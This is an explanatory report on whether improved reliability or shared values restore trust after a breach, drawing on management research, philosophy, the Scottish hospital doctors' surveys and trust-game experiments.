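# Does Better Reliability Restore Trust, or Are Shared Values Required?

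## What trust, reliability and shared values mean in this research

Research on trust repair covers what happens to trust after one party lets another down, and what the party at fault can do about it. Most of it comes from management research and social psychology, though philosophers have supplied many of the distinctions. Trust often needs repair. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, cite a survey in which 55 per cent of respondents said their employer had broken a psychological contract, an unwritten understanding of what each side owes the other. The party at fault usually promises to perform better. Researchers disagree about whether better performance is enough, or whether the injured party must also come to believe that the other's values are acceptable, or even shared.

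Suppose an accountant files a tax return that understates her client's capital gains. She may not have known the relevant part of the tax code, or she may have known it and understated the gains on purpose. The return is the same in both cases, but the client learns something different about her. Kim and colleagues built an experiment on these two explanations. Researchers call a breach a competence violation when people attribute it to a lack of skill or knowledge, and an integrity violation when people attribute it to bad principles or intent. If the accountant promises to study the tax code, she has a good answer to the charge of ignorance. Her promise does little to answer the charge of dishonesty, because a client who thinks she cheated never doubted that she could file a correct return.

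### Beliefs, intentions and behaviour

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on positive expectations of its intentions or behaviour. The emphasis on vulnerability draws heavily on Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* added that the willingness must hold whether or not one can monitor or control the other party. Someone who is vulnerable has something important to lose. A client who double-checks every line of a tax return prepared for them risks very little and so shows very little trust.

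Researchers measure trust as beliefs, intentions or behaviour. Trusting beliefs are opinions about the other party, for instance that an accountant knows her job and is honest. A trusting intention is the willingness to take a risk on her, such as letting her handle next year's return unchecked. Trusting behaviour is taking that risk, in this case by handing over the papers. Beliefs and intentions seem to be separate in people's minds. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, describe two questionnaire studies that tried to separate the components of trust. In both, what people thought and what they felt about the other party were practically indistinguishable, but their intentions were distinct.

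Behaviour depends on more than trust. Mayer and colleagues propose that people weigh their trust in the other party against the risk they see in the situation, and act only if the trust is greater. "Risk" here covers everything apart from the other party, such as the size of the possible loss. So a client might give an accountant a simple tax return but hold back a complicated one, without changing their opinion of the accountant. Behaviour can also recover without any change in trust if somebody lowers the stakes.

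This matters because a tradition of research infers trust from behaviour. Its standard tool is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Experimenters count cooperative moves as trust. But Lewicki and colleagues point out that players also change their moves by mistake or out of boredom. A rise in cooperation is therefore a rather poor gauge of a rise in trust. The choice of measure can matter even within one study. Kim and colleagues found the pattern they had predicted when they asked participants whether they would hire the accountant, but not on a general scale of willingness to take risks with her.

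### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reviewed 23 earlier accounts of trust, one of which listed ten characteristics, and argued that three characteristics account for most of what makes a party seem worth trusting.

- **Ability** (many papers say competence) is the skill and knowledge that a task needs. It is specific to a domain: a firm may trust an analyst with its figures and not with its most important customer.
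- **Benevolence** is wanting to do good to the trusting party, apart from one's own gain. The standard example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without having to and without reward.
- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. A company devoted to profit at all costs does stick to a principle, but it will not get credit for integrity from anyone who rejects that principle.

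Each can be high while another is low. A potential mentor may be brilliant and honest but have no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who would then have good reason to hesitate before admitting a mistake. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, which matters most when they know little about the other party.

The model's feedback loop is the part relevant to trust repair. After someone takes a risk on another party, the outcome changes her view of that party's ability, benevolence or integrity, and so changes her trust. Mayer and colleagues note that a manager may attribute an employee's good or bad performance to any of the three, depending on the situation. Similarly, how the client explains the error in her tax return determines which belief she revises, and therefore which one needs repair.

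Reliability, meaning consistent and successful performance of a task over time, spans two factors in this scheme rather than being a separate one. Success is mostly a matter of ability, while consistency falls under integrity, where Mayer and colleagues put promise-keeping and the match between a party's words and its actions. (They mention in a footnote that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* similarly counted reliability with honesty as part of a speaker's character.) A good record can therefore bear on values as well as competence. Ten years of correct returns, each delivered on the promised day, are evidence of skill and also some evidence of principle.

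However, consistency doesn't always build trust, because a party can be consistently selfish. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. He is entirely predictable, which is why nobody will risk telling him anything. How a consistent record affects trust depends on what the party has consistently done and why people think it did so.

### Three meanings of "values"

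"Values" is a more confusing term than "reliability" because writers use it for three different beliefs about the other party. The first is that the party holds the same values as oneself on the matter at hand. Papers call this value congruence or value similarity, and it is what "shared values" means in this report. The second is only that the party's principles are acceptable, which is called integrity. The third is that the party has good will towards oneself, which is called benevolence.

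Sitkin and Roth, whose 1993 theory gives shared values the central role, defined value congruence as the compatibility of an employee's beliefs and values with the organisation's culture. Mayer and colleagues call this a narrower idea than integrity, because it concerns whether the employee's values match the organisation's, not whether the trusting person finds them acceptable. Yet a few pages later, to show that their three factors cover earlier models, they treat value congruence as parallel to integrity.

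People can trust a party whose values are very different from their own. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), observes that soldiers who lay down their arms and raise a white flag trust the enemy not to shoot. The two sides may disagree about everything they have been fighting over, but the surrendering side only needs the enemy to hold to the principle that one does not fire on people who have surrendered. Similarly, a client who thinks taxes are far too high can trust an accountant who thinks they are too low, as long as both accept that a return must be truthful. An accountant who shared the client's resentment of the tax office might be more willing to falsify the figures.

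A person can also have good will towards someone without having acceptable principles. Mayer and colleagues imagine a manager who looks after one favoured employee, at the expense of others if necessary. The employee has every sign that the manager is benevolent towards her, but she still has reason to wonder when the manager will sacrifice her too.

The three beliefs tend to go together. According to Mayer and colleagues, an employee who finds that a new supervisor has attitudes like her own will also think the supervisor has more good will towards her. A researcher who finds that similar values go with higher trust may therefore be detecting the effect of perceived good will. Philosophers disagree about which of the three beliefs trust requires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*. Some hold that trust involves an expectation of shared values, norms or interests,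 because a person can be dependably kind to us without considering what we think is important. Others think it is enough for a stranger to be committed to common decency. The second view seems closer to how people deal with strangers day to day, though it may not apply to close or long-lasting relationships.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work or happen, without any view about whether the other party means well. People can rely on alarm clocks in this way, and also on each other. Baier's main example is a shop where somebody has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go will keep buying there. They may count on the new security guards to deter poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's interest in profit to make him careful. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier writes. On her account, trust is reliance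 on another's good will rather than on habit, fear or self-interest.

She tests for trust by looking at how people react to failure. Kant's neighbours are said to have timed their day by his regular walks. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because betrayal is possible only where there was trust.

Critics argue that trust may not require good will, since we seem able to trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well. Relying on someone's good will may not be enough for trust either, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Two of the rival accounts covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy do not require good will. Russell Hardin grounds trustworthiness in self-interest, so that you are trustworthy to me if you take my interests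 into account because you want our relationship to continue. Critics object that this describes only reliability. An employer might treat the women on his staff well only because he likes to daydream about them, and they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew. Katherine Hawley holds that a trustworthy person is one who lives up to her commitments, whatever her motive.

Part of the disagreement over whether reliability restores trust is about what counts as trust. Suppose the accountant now files flawless returns, but only because she fears losing her licence. By Hawley's standard she is trustworthy in this respect, but by Baier's, a client who counts on that fear is relying on her without trusting her. The definition most trust-repair researchers use does not settle the matter, because it covers positive expectations of either intentions or behaviour.

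### Lost trust and active distrust

A client can stop trusting her accountant without distrusting her, because distrust is a definite expectation of harm or bad intent. Karen Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, describes a neutral space between trust and distrust, and most people are neutral in this way towards most of the world. Distrust is also more than a decision not to rely on somebody. I may leave a colleague out of a project because she is busy, which gives her no cause for offence. A chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020) similarly argues that it is no insult to recognise that a person cannot be relied on to be gregarious, but that distrusting a person means thinking badly of them.

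Lewicki and colleagues associate low trust with hesitancy and a lack of hope, and high distrust with fear, scepticism and vigilance. People act on high distrust by checking, monitoring and holding back information. In the tax case, ignorance of the code would probably make the client hesitant, while deliberate falsification would put her on guard. The match is not perfect, since people can also distrust somebody who is merely careless.

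Researchers still disagree about whether trust and distrust are two separate scales or two ends of one. Many questionnaires use a single scale and count a distrustful answer as low trust. Lewicki and his co-authors favour two scales, partly because one relationship can contain both trust and distrust. For example, a husband may trust his wife with the children but not with the sports car. But these are different matters, and philosophers generally hold that nobody can trust and distrust the same person about the same thing. The evidence is limited. Saunders and colleagues had 56 people in two organisations sort cards and give in-depth interviews about their feelings at work. They found little sign of trust and distrust coexisting, and some support for the idea that they involve different expectations. Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017) criticise work on organisational distrust for lacking coherence.

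To regain trust, a party has to give people grounds for good expectations again. If people distrust it, rather than merely no longer trusting it, it must first overcome their bad expectations.

### What "restored" can mean

Trust repair is anything done after a breach to make trusting beliefs, intentions or behaviour more positive. Researchers differ on how much improvement counts as repair. In *How Can It Be Made Right Again?*, Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger (2022) count any increase above the level just after the breach, and reserve "complete repair" for a return to the level before it. Suppose a client's trust stood at 6 on a seven-point scale, fell to 2 after the faulty return and then rose to 3. By their definition, repair has taken place, though few clients would say they trusted the accountant again. Similarly, an experimenter who compares two kinds of apology may show that one leaves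 trust higher than the other without showing that either restored it to its original level.

Trust can be hard to restore to its earlier level. Kim and colleagues point out that people often start with surprisingly high trust in strangers because they assume that others are trustworthy until proven otherwise. A breach destroys that assumption. Trust may then fall below its starting level, leaving the party at fault with more trust to build than when the relationship began.

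People can also cooperate without trust, which can look like restored trust. Mayer and colleagues say this can happen when an outside power will punish any deceit, when nothing important is at stake, or when the other party's own motives happen to align with what one wants. The client may go back to her accountant because a second firm now reviews every return. An observer who saw only the renewed contract would conclude that trust had recovered. One could test this by removing the reviewer and seeing whether the client stayed.

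### Three answers

The main positions on trust repair differ over what has to change in the injured party's mind. One view, based on Sitkin and Roth's theory, is that once people suspect a clash of values, reliable performance will not restore trust unless they come to believe that the other party shares their values. Others hold that a long enough record of reliable conduct rebuilds trust, because people judge a party's intentions largely by what it does. A third position, drawn mainly from Kim and colleagues, is that the remedy must match the breach. Evidence of better performance can repair trust after a competence violation, but an integrity violation requires something that changes people's view of the party's principles or intent.

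## The view that trust cannot return without shared values

Organisations often respond to a lack of trust with contracts, formal rules and official procedures, which researchers call legalistic remedies. Research had suggested that these remedies fail to restore trust, and Sitkin and Roth (1993) set out to explain why in *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic “Remedies” for Trust/Distrust*. They argued that trust has two dimensions, task-specific reliability (the belief that somebody will do a particular job dependably) and value congruence (shared values). Legalistic remedies address worries about reliability but not about values.

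Strictly speaking, this theory is about rules. To conclude from it that better performance cannot restore trust, we must also assume that a run of good performance, like a rule, addresses only worries about reliability. That assumption is plausible when the good performance is forced, but more doubtful when the party at fault could have behaved badly and chose not to.

### From one failure to general distrust

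The argument has four steps:

1. When people put a failure down to the demands of one task, they trust the other party less with that task and about as much as before with everything else.
2. When they read a failure as a sign of alien values, they expect trouble in every task, because a person's values affect whatever she does. Sitkin and Roth reserve the word "distrust" for this state.
3. Formal rules specify how someone must do a task and what happens if she doesn't. They can therefore reassure people who doubt her reliability, but they give no reason to think that her values have changed.
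4. Rules also make a relationship more impersonal, which puts more distance between people who already suspect each other.

If the accountant understated her client's capital gains because she didn't know the relevant rule, the client has reason to check her next capital gains calculation, but not to worry about whether she keeps his affairs confidential. If he decides that she sees nothing wrong with lying when it benefits her, he will worry about confidentiality and her invoices too. A contract that requires a second signature on every return would address his worry about her calculations, but not his worries about her honesty.

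The weaker version of the claim about rules is that they do nothing to reduce distrust. The sociologist Joel Podolny, summarising the theory, gives a stronger version, in which laws and regulations work as deterrents where people merely lack trust but make matters worse where people believe the other side has a different value system. Only the fourth step supports the stronger version, and researchers have since studied it directly with contracts and monitoring.

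A later idea gives the best reason to doubt that performance alone could repair distrust. Sitkin and Bijlsma-Frankema, whom *Hospital Doctors' Trust Relations at Work* quotes, describe distrust as "an all-encompassing negative lens" through which people see the other party. If that is right, good performance may not count in the other party's favour. For example, a hospital manager might promise to cut waiting times and do so on schedule. A doctor who already thinks he cares about targets and not about patients would see this as confirmation. However, she can dismiss good performance this way only when it fits her suspicion. She would find it harder to explain away a manager who missed a target, to his own disadvantage, so that the sickest patients could go first.

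### Employees with HIV/AIDS

Sitkin and Roth illustrated their theory with the way organisations responded to employees with HIV/AIDS. In the early 1990s no treatment could control the illness for long, and many people associated it with homosexuality and drug use. A companion paper, *Legalistic organizational responses to catastrophic illness*, argues that this stigma made employers concerned about avoiding lawsuits and legal penalties, keeping their legitimacy, and protecting their employees' rights. Many employers responded in a legalistic way.

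The theory explains why such a response might not restore trust. Suppose an employer lets anyone with the illness keep their job as long as a doctor certifies that they are fit to work. The certificate is evidence of reliability, since it shows that an employee can still do the job. But colleagues who shun him because they disapprove of how they imagine he lives never doubted that. The policy gives them no reason to change their minds about him, and it may set him further apart by making him the subject of a special procedure.

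This case is an especially clear example of reliability failing to help, because the employee may have had a perfect record throughout. But he has not let anyone down, which makes the case an odd guide to trust repair. His colleagues distrust him because of a stigma, and they may be imagining the clash of values. Fear of infection concerns neither his values nor his performance, so a colleague could share all of his values and still refuse to share an office with him. Accurate information about how the virus spreads might reassure such a colleague more than any evidence about values.

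According to *Legalistic organizational responses to catastrophic illness*, legalistic approaches protected organisations' liability and legitimacy well but protected employees' rights only in part. If employers adopted the policies mainly to stay out of court, the policies did roughly what their designers wanted, and their failure to restore trust would be weak evidence that rules cannot restore it.

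Sitkin and Roth present the case as an illustration that supports their main propositions. An illustration can show that a theory's terms apply to real events and that the theory makes sense of them, but it is weak evidence that the theory is true, since theorists naturally pick cases that fit. A test would need cases that could have contradicted the theory. For example, one could compare workplaces that adopted the same policy but differed in how much staff saw the illness as a moral matter. If the theory is right, the policy should work better where staff saw it less as a moral matter.

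### Judges and administrators

*Distrust in the Balance* (Bijlsma-Frankema, Sitkin and Weibel, 2015) came closer to observing distrust as it grew between people who worked together. It used case study data from a reorganised court where judges and administrators had come to distrust each other. The paper combined these data with earlier work on distrust, the escalation of conflicts, and the relations between professionals and the organisations that employ them. In the resulting model, distrust reinforces itself because each side's perceptions shape its behaviour, which then worsens the other side's perceptions.

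Their main addition to the 1993 theory is a model of how a clash of values spreads, which *Hospital Doctors' Trust Relations at Work* sets out in two stages. In the first, people notice that the other side has different values on one matter, and their trust falls roughly in proportion to the clash, but only on that matter. Such clashes accumulate and reinforce each other until, at some threshold, people stop treating them as separate and trust turns abruptly into distrust. In the second stage, people react out of all proportion to each new offence.

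Suppose the administrators ask judges to report how long each case takes. One judge concludes that they value speed over careful judgment, but she still trusts them to run the building and pay the staff. Similar disputes follow over courtrooms and the hiring of clerks. After the third or fourth, she decides that the administrators have the wrong priorities altogether, and when a delivery of paper arrives late, she takes it as further proof of their contempt for the law.

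The two-stage model modifies the original view by holding that people can recognise a clash of values and still trust the other side in most respects, provided that the clash stays confined to one matter. On this model, distrust arises when people generalise from particular differences to a judgment about the other side as a whole, rather than from the differences alone. Settling such disputes early and separately should therefore help protect trust, even if the underlying disagreement remains.

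The evidence for the tipping point is thin. Bijlsma-Frankema and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it, because distrust had already set in when they arrived at the court. They had to rely partly on people's recollections, and a judge who now thinks that administrators have no respect for the law will probably remember the early disputes as clashes of values, whatever they seemed to be at the time. The reorganisation also presumably changed who had power over whom as well as whose values prevailed, and a study of a single court cannot separate the two effects.

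Some later work points in the same direction. In 2023 Hurmelinna-Laukkanen and colleagues described how information-security experts in financial organisations welcomed a new technology, became more aware of its privacy risks, and eventually resisted it collectively, which the researchers treat as a tipping point into distrust. Chen, Balabanis and Qin, in *Advancing Theoretical Integration of Distrust*, reviewed studies from 1998 to 2024 and describe distrust spilling over across market settings. Their review supports the idea that distrust spreads, but not the claim that it spreads because people perceive a clash of values.

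### Hospital doctors and a broken promise

*Hospital Doctors' Trust Relations at Work* covers a longer period, and its findings only partly fit the values view. The researchers analysed about 116,000 words that senior hospital doctors in Scotland's National Health Service (NHS) wrote in answer to open questions in three surveys. They coded the answers for signs of trust, based on beliefs about managers' ability, benevolence and integrity, and for signs of distrust, including a clash of values and a desire to leave.

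| Survey | Doctors surveyed | Doctors whose comments the researchers analysed | State of trust, on the researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,058, across Scotland | 430 | Low trust, low distrust |
| 2020 | 266, in one health board | 190 | High trust, low distrust |
| 2023 | 1,698, across Scotland | 900 | Low trust, high distrust |

In 2015 many doctors already saw a clash of values. They thought managers cared about money and government targets while doctors cared about patients. They also complained that managers couldn't organise the flow of patients, didn't know their staff and in some cases bullied them. But these complaints were about specific problems, and the doctors often added that some managers were good or that the job was hard.

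The first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic changed this. Managers let doctors reorganise care themselves, decisions that used to take months went through quickly, and the doctors felt valued by their leaders and the public. Their comments became hopeful, and many wanted the new way of working to last. By 2023 that way of working had gone, and doctors wrote about autocratic decisions, lies and a failing system. Many planned to retire early or cut their hours.

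The researchers trace the distrust to a broken promise. They argue that the doctors took their freedom in 2020 as a sign that the old regime would not return, valued this greatly, and felt betrayed when it did. In their account, people react more strongly when a promise seems explicit, when they hold leaders personally responsible for breaking it, and when they care a lot about what it covered. They also propose that trust turns into distrust faster when people blame the whole system and not just their local managers.

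It isn't clear that anybody made such a promise. Research on unwritten psychological contracts suggests that people perceive a breach either when the other party fails to meet an obligation it knows about, or when the two sides understood the obligation differently. Managers who saw the arrangements of 2020 as emergency measures might have been surprised to learn that they had promised anything. If so, some of the distrust rests on a misunderstanding, and a conversation about expectations might have prevented it without changing anyone's values.

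The researchers think that feeling betrayed is a different route to distrust from a clash of values, and say that their results contradict work that treats distrust mainly as the product of a general clash. A defender of the older view might agree only in part, since the perceived gap in values also grew. In 2015 doctors mentioned this gap less often and on fewer matters, but by 2023 it extended to many aspects of the organisation, and one doctor wrote that the values of the NHS were no longer their own. The three surveys cannot show whether doctors felt betrayed because they saw that managers had different values, or decided that managers had different values because they felt betrayed.

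The answer also depends on what "values" means. Keeping promises is part of integrity, so a broken promise is evidence about someone's principles, but it doesn't necessarily show that the two parties want different things. A doctor and a manager could agree entirely about what matters in a hospital, and the doctor could still distrust the manager for breaking a promise. To that extent, the study supports the idea that people care about more than performance, but counts against the narrower claim that they need shared values.

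The study has weaknesses that bear on both readings. Its three surveys asked different things. The 2020 survey asked doctors to reflect on the first phase of the pandemic, while the 2023 survey asked about their intentions to retire. The researchers counted a desire to leave as a sign of distrust, so the 2023 survey was likely to find a lot of it, but some doctors wanted to leave for other reasons, such as avoiding a tax penalty on their pensions. The surveys were also snapshots, so they don't follow individual doctors from trust to distrust. In the abstract, the researchers call the distrust of 2023 pervasive, but in the discussion they say it was in most cases confined to particular matters, which is how they can argue that it existed alongside trust. If the discussion is right, many of these doctors never reached the state that Sitkin and Roth call distrust.

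Guo and colleagues also list many sources of distrust in organisations, of which perceived value incongruence is only one. Others are breaches of contract, an accumulation of apparent falsehoods, competition for scarce resources, surveillance, and a personal tendency towards paranoid thinking. A defender of the view could argue that some of these work by making people suspect a clash of values. That seems plausible for falsehoods but less so for scarce resources, since two departments may distrust each other because they want exactly the same thing and can't both have it.

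### Causes and cures

A clash of values could be the only cause of distrust without shared values being the only cure. A quarrel over an unpaid debt may outlast the repayment, or it may end without repayment because the two people have found a reason to get on. The view also requires that reliable conduct leaves distrust in place and that a belief in shared values removes it. To test these two claims, a researcher would recruit people who already distrust someone, show some of them a long record of good conduct and others evidence of shared values, and compare how far each group's trust recovered. The studies of the court and the hospitals did not do this.

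Bijlsma-Frankema and colleagues are more tentative about how to repair distrust, offering only inferences from their model. Two of them had earlier given a conference paper, *Turning the Tables on Inter-Group Distrust*, on loosening the borders between judges and administrators in a court. In *Distrust*, a critical review of the field, Six and Latusek (2023) conclude that researchers still need to pay more attention to how distrust develops. In a talk that the Fuqua School of Business summarised in *How to Build Bridges Between Polarized Groups*, Sitkin recommended finding narrow values that two hostile groups share and using them to start breaking down the barrier between the groups. This requires much less than general agreement. Judges and administrators, for example, might start by agreeing that no defendant should wait a year for a hearing.

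The nearest thing to a recovery in these studies is the rise in trust among the Scottish doctors in 2020, despite the clash of values many had reported in 2015. The rise followed a change in how managers behaved. Doctors praised their leaders' competence and support but said little directly about their integrity. The researchers infer that values had also moved closer together, but their evidence for this is largely the same supportive behaviour. Someone who holds that trust requires shared values can accept all of this, because the doctors in 2015 had low trust but did not yet distrust their managers. Still, the episode suggests that people who have not reached distrust may revise their view of the other side's values by watching how it behaves.

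## The view that a record of reliable conduct rebuilds trust

The Scottish doctors' trust rose in 2020 after their managers began to behave differently, without anyone first having to convince the doctors that the two sides shared the same values. The second view holds that trust usually returns this way, with people taking risks on the other party again after seeing it behave well for long enough. Supporters of this view argue that most trust never depended on shared values, so repairing it shouldn't require them. They also cite experimental evidence that people who have been let down by a partner trust that partner again once they see enough good conduct.

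### Trust as encapsulated interest

Russell Hardin's account of trustworthiness requires very little, resting on the other party's wish to keep a relationship going. He calls it encapsulated interest because this wish makes one person's interests part of the other's. InterPARES Trust's bibliography entry *Hardin 2002* quotes this idea from his book *Trust and Trustworthiness*.

Suppose the accountant earns a good fee from her client every year and expects to lose him if she files another false return. This gives her a reason to get his return right and him a reason to trust her with it, even if he doesn't believe that she likes him or agrees with him about taxes. Encapsulated interest is more than a coincidence of interests. An oncoming driver keeps to his side of the road to protect himself, whoever is coming the other way, but the accountant is careful with this client's return because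 she wants to keep him.

If Hardin is right, the injured party needs to learn after a breach that the other side now has an interest in treating it well. A good record can show this, because each year in which the accountant could have cut corners and didn't is some evidence that she values the client's business. But his view implies that even a long record gives limited reason for trust when the relationship is about to end. A client who hears that his accountant will retire next month has less reason to trust her with this year's return, however good the last ten were.

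### Stages of trust

Roy Lewicki and Barbara Bunker (1996) describe three stages in which trust grows in working relationships. It begins as calculus-based trust, in which each side expects the other to keep its word because it would gain by doing so and lose by not doing so. For example, a new client trusts an accountant because he thinks she would not risk her licence over his small account. After many dealings, people may reach knowledge-based trust, in which each knows the other well enough to predict what the other will do. The client now knows that the accountant is slow in March but never guesses at a figure. In the last stage, identification-based trust, the two sides have come to want the same things, so each can let the other act on its behalf without checking.

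Lewicki and Bunker place shared values in identification-based trust, which they think only a few relationships reach. The founders of a small firm might reach it, but a client and his accountant can work together happily for decades without it. On this theory shared values are a late product of trust, so it would be strange to require them for restoring trust in a relationship that never had them.

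However, the theory gives less support to the idea that a good record repairs trust. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, take Lewicki and Bunker's work to suggest that a breach may do permanent harm. They also cite a related model by Lewicki and Wiethoff in which breaches have worse consequences in established relationships than in new ones. Perhaps a record restores some kinds of trust and not others. For example, a client who had thought of his accountant as a friend might go back to relying on her predictions of his tax bill but never let her sign for him again.

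### A partner who improves

Schweitzer and colleagues used a game to test whether good conduct is enough to rebuild trust. The 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds. In each round, a participant had $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. (They could also take $3 and leave $3, but rarely did.) Passing the $6 tripled it to $18, and the partner then chose how much to return. Participants should therefore pass the money if they expected at least a fair split and keep it if they expected nothing back.

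The partner was fictional, and the experimenters had decided that "he" would return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even in rounds when they kept their money, so everyone saw the same two bad acts followed by good ones. At the end, the experimenters drew one round at random and paid participants what they had earned in it.

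Only the partner's handwritten messages varied. Half of the participants got a lie before each bad round. In the first lie the partner offered to return $12, and in the second he assured them that this time he really would. Before round 3, the first good round, he sent a promise, an apology, both or neither. In the promise he said he would return $9 every round, including the last. In the apology he admitted that he had "really screwed up" and said he was very sorry, but offered no explanation or compensation.

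The average earnings in the paper imply the following rates of passing. The long-term level is the rate at which the researchers' statistical model predicts passing would settle if the good conduct continued indefinitely.

| Messages from the partner | Passed in rounds 1–2 | Passed in rounds 3–6 | Predicted long-term level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 57% | 89% |
| Promise | 50% | 86% | 90% |
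| Apology | 32% | 62% | 92% |
| Promise and apology | 58% | 79% | 86% |
| Lies, then nothing | 71% | 36% | 52% |
| Lies, then promise | 65% | 47% | 60% |
| Lies, then apology | 62% | 39% | 58% |
| Lies, then promise and apology | 69% | 50% | 73% |

Where the partner had not lied, good conduct restored trust even without a promise or an apology. The promise mostly sped up recovery. In round 3, before anyone had seen a good return, it raised the chance of passing by 58 percentage points. By round 6 the advantage had shrunk to 7 points, which could easily have been chance, and the predicted long-term advantage was zero. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a promise signals an intention to change, and that after several rounds the partner's actions convey the same message. The apology alone had no reliable effect on recovery.

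These results probably overstate how well a good record restores trust outside the laboratory. The researchers acknowledge that their design favours recovery, because participants kept seeing the partner's choices even after they had stopped taking any risk on him. An employee who distrusts her boss may also keep seeing how he behaves, because she still works for him. But a client who has moved to another accountant may never learn that the first one now files accurate returns. The participants were also dealing with an anonymous stranger, so there was no long relationship for the breach to damage.

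### What the lies changed

Most people would see the difference between the two kinds of breach. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, gives the example of a friend who forgets to return a rented DVD for you. You might well lend him another. But if he tells you he has returned it and you then see it on top of his television, you might not lend him another, even if he apologises and promises to follow through next time.

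In the game, the effect of the lies appeared gradually. Among participants who received no later message, those the partner had lied to were just as likely to pass in round 3 as those who had received no lies. As the good returns came in, they were less likely to pass than the others, by 15 points in round 4, 30 in round 5 and 36 in round 6. So the lies seem to have reduced trust mainly by making people learn less from the good conduct that followed. They also removed most of the promise's effect, which was 51 points smaller in round 3 after a lie.

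This is a serious problem for the view that a record is enough, because the record was identical in both groups. A partner who returns nothing might be greedy, but he might also have misunderstood the game or have been testing the participant. If he has just offered to return $12, he evidently planned to take the money. He has also shown that he will act friendly in order to profit later, which gives a second reading to each $9 he returns. It could be fair dealing or preparation for another grab. (People may also treat a dishonest act as better evidence of character than an honest one, which is central to the third view.)

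Schweitzer and colleagues' data are too weak to support their conclusion that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. They extrapolated from the four rounds of recovery they observed before the final one, and the predicted long-term gap of 37 points is only about 1.9 times its standard error. Participants who heard both a promise and an apology after the lies were projected to pass 73 per cent of the time, slightly more often than when the lies were fooling them. A record of fifty rounds, or five years, might close most of the gap.

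The claim that trust was "restored" without deception also needs some care, because good conduct may have built new trust in a stranger as much as it repaired lost trust. In the groups that were not lied to, passing rates were heading for levels far above those of the first two rounds. Those early rates are a poor measure of initial trust, because the partner had already kept everything once before round 2, but some of the later trust was probably new.

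The effect of the lies doesn't show that shared values are necessary, either. The experimenters told nobody anything about the partner's values, yet most participants who had received no lies eventually chose to pass. Those who had been lied to lacked a reason to think him honest, and one can think a person honest without agreeing with him about much else.

### Paying for a breach

The partner in this game went back to fair dealing but never made up for what he had taken. Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002), in *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, studied whether making up for it helps. Students played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that they took for another person. Each point they earned added one percentage point to their chance of winning $10. In each round, mutual cooperation earned each player 3.6 points and mutual defection almost nothing. A player who defected against a cooperator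 got 4 points, and the cooperator got none.

After 5 or 15 rounds of cooperation the partner defected, and kept defecting until cooperation had broken down. It either admitted that it had been trying to do better for itself or claimed that the experimenter had taken the wrong card. It later told every student that it was sorry and wanted to go back to cooperating. Then it made one of four offers:

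- to cooperate if the student would;
- to cooperate for one round while the student defected and took the maximum;
- to do the same for two rounds;
- to let the student name the price, by asking what it would take for the student to cooperate again.

Bottom and colleagues looked mainly at the last five rounds, which the experimenter announced in advance. A purely self-interested player has no reason to cooperate once the end is near, so they took any cooperation in those rounds as a strong sign of repair. Apologies and explanations helped somewhat, but amends helped significantly more. When the breach came early, admitting it worked better than denying it. At first, many students ignored the request to name a price. The researchers decided that its wording put the burden of repair on the victim, and recruited forty more students to test a version in which the partner asked what *it* could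 do.

Compared with a round of ordinary cooperation, a round of amends gave the student an extra 0.4 points, or about four cents, and cost the partner 3.6 points, or 36 cents. I would not expect an extra four cents to make anyone forgive a partner.

The cost to the partner is a more likely explanation, since it made the apology harder to dismiss as empty words. On Hardin's account, someone who gives up 36 cents to restart a relationship shows that they value the relationship. The offer also let students see, without risking anything, whether the partner would keep its word.

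Amends are a form of conduct, so this result fits the view that conduct rebuilds trust. But it suggests that making amends is more effective than just going back to normal. An accountant who refunds her fee and pays the client's penalty compensates the client for her mistake, which filing a correct return next year would not do. Because every student received an apology, the experiment doesn't show whether amends would work without one.

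### Whether people think character can change

The same good conduct can also affect two observers differently. In *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*, Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Wood (2010) traced part of this difference to beliefs about whether moral character can change. Volunteers first read an essay arguing either that people can become more ethical or that they cannot, according to *I'm sorry, I've changed, I promise*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the study. They then played a similar $6 trust game with a computerised partner that kept the money a couple of times, apologised and promised to do better. Volunteers who had read that character can change were much more likely to trust the partner again.

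The essays contained no information about the partner, yet they changed what his later behaviour meant to readers. Someone who believes people can reform may see a fair return after two thefts as a sign of reform, while someone who doesn't must explain it another way, since they think the thefts have already shown what he is like. A good record therefore rebuilds trust only among people who are willing to believe that the party behind it could have changed.

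Belief in fixed character sometimes helps the party at fault. In an earlier working paper, *Beyond Belief* (2008), Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Laura Kray led some people to believe that negotiating ability is fixed and others that it can change. Participants then learned that their counterpart in a negotiation had deceived them. Those who thought ability was fixed discounted the bad news and kept trusting the counterpart, while the others lost trust. The paper also cites research in which supervisors who saw people as fixed were slower to notice that a subordinate's performance had improved or declined. Such people seem to hold on to their first impression, so a breach at the start of a relationship may be much harder to repair with them than one that follows years of good service.

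### Calculation or trust

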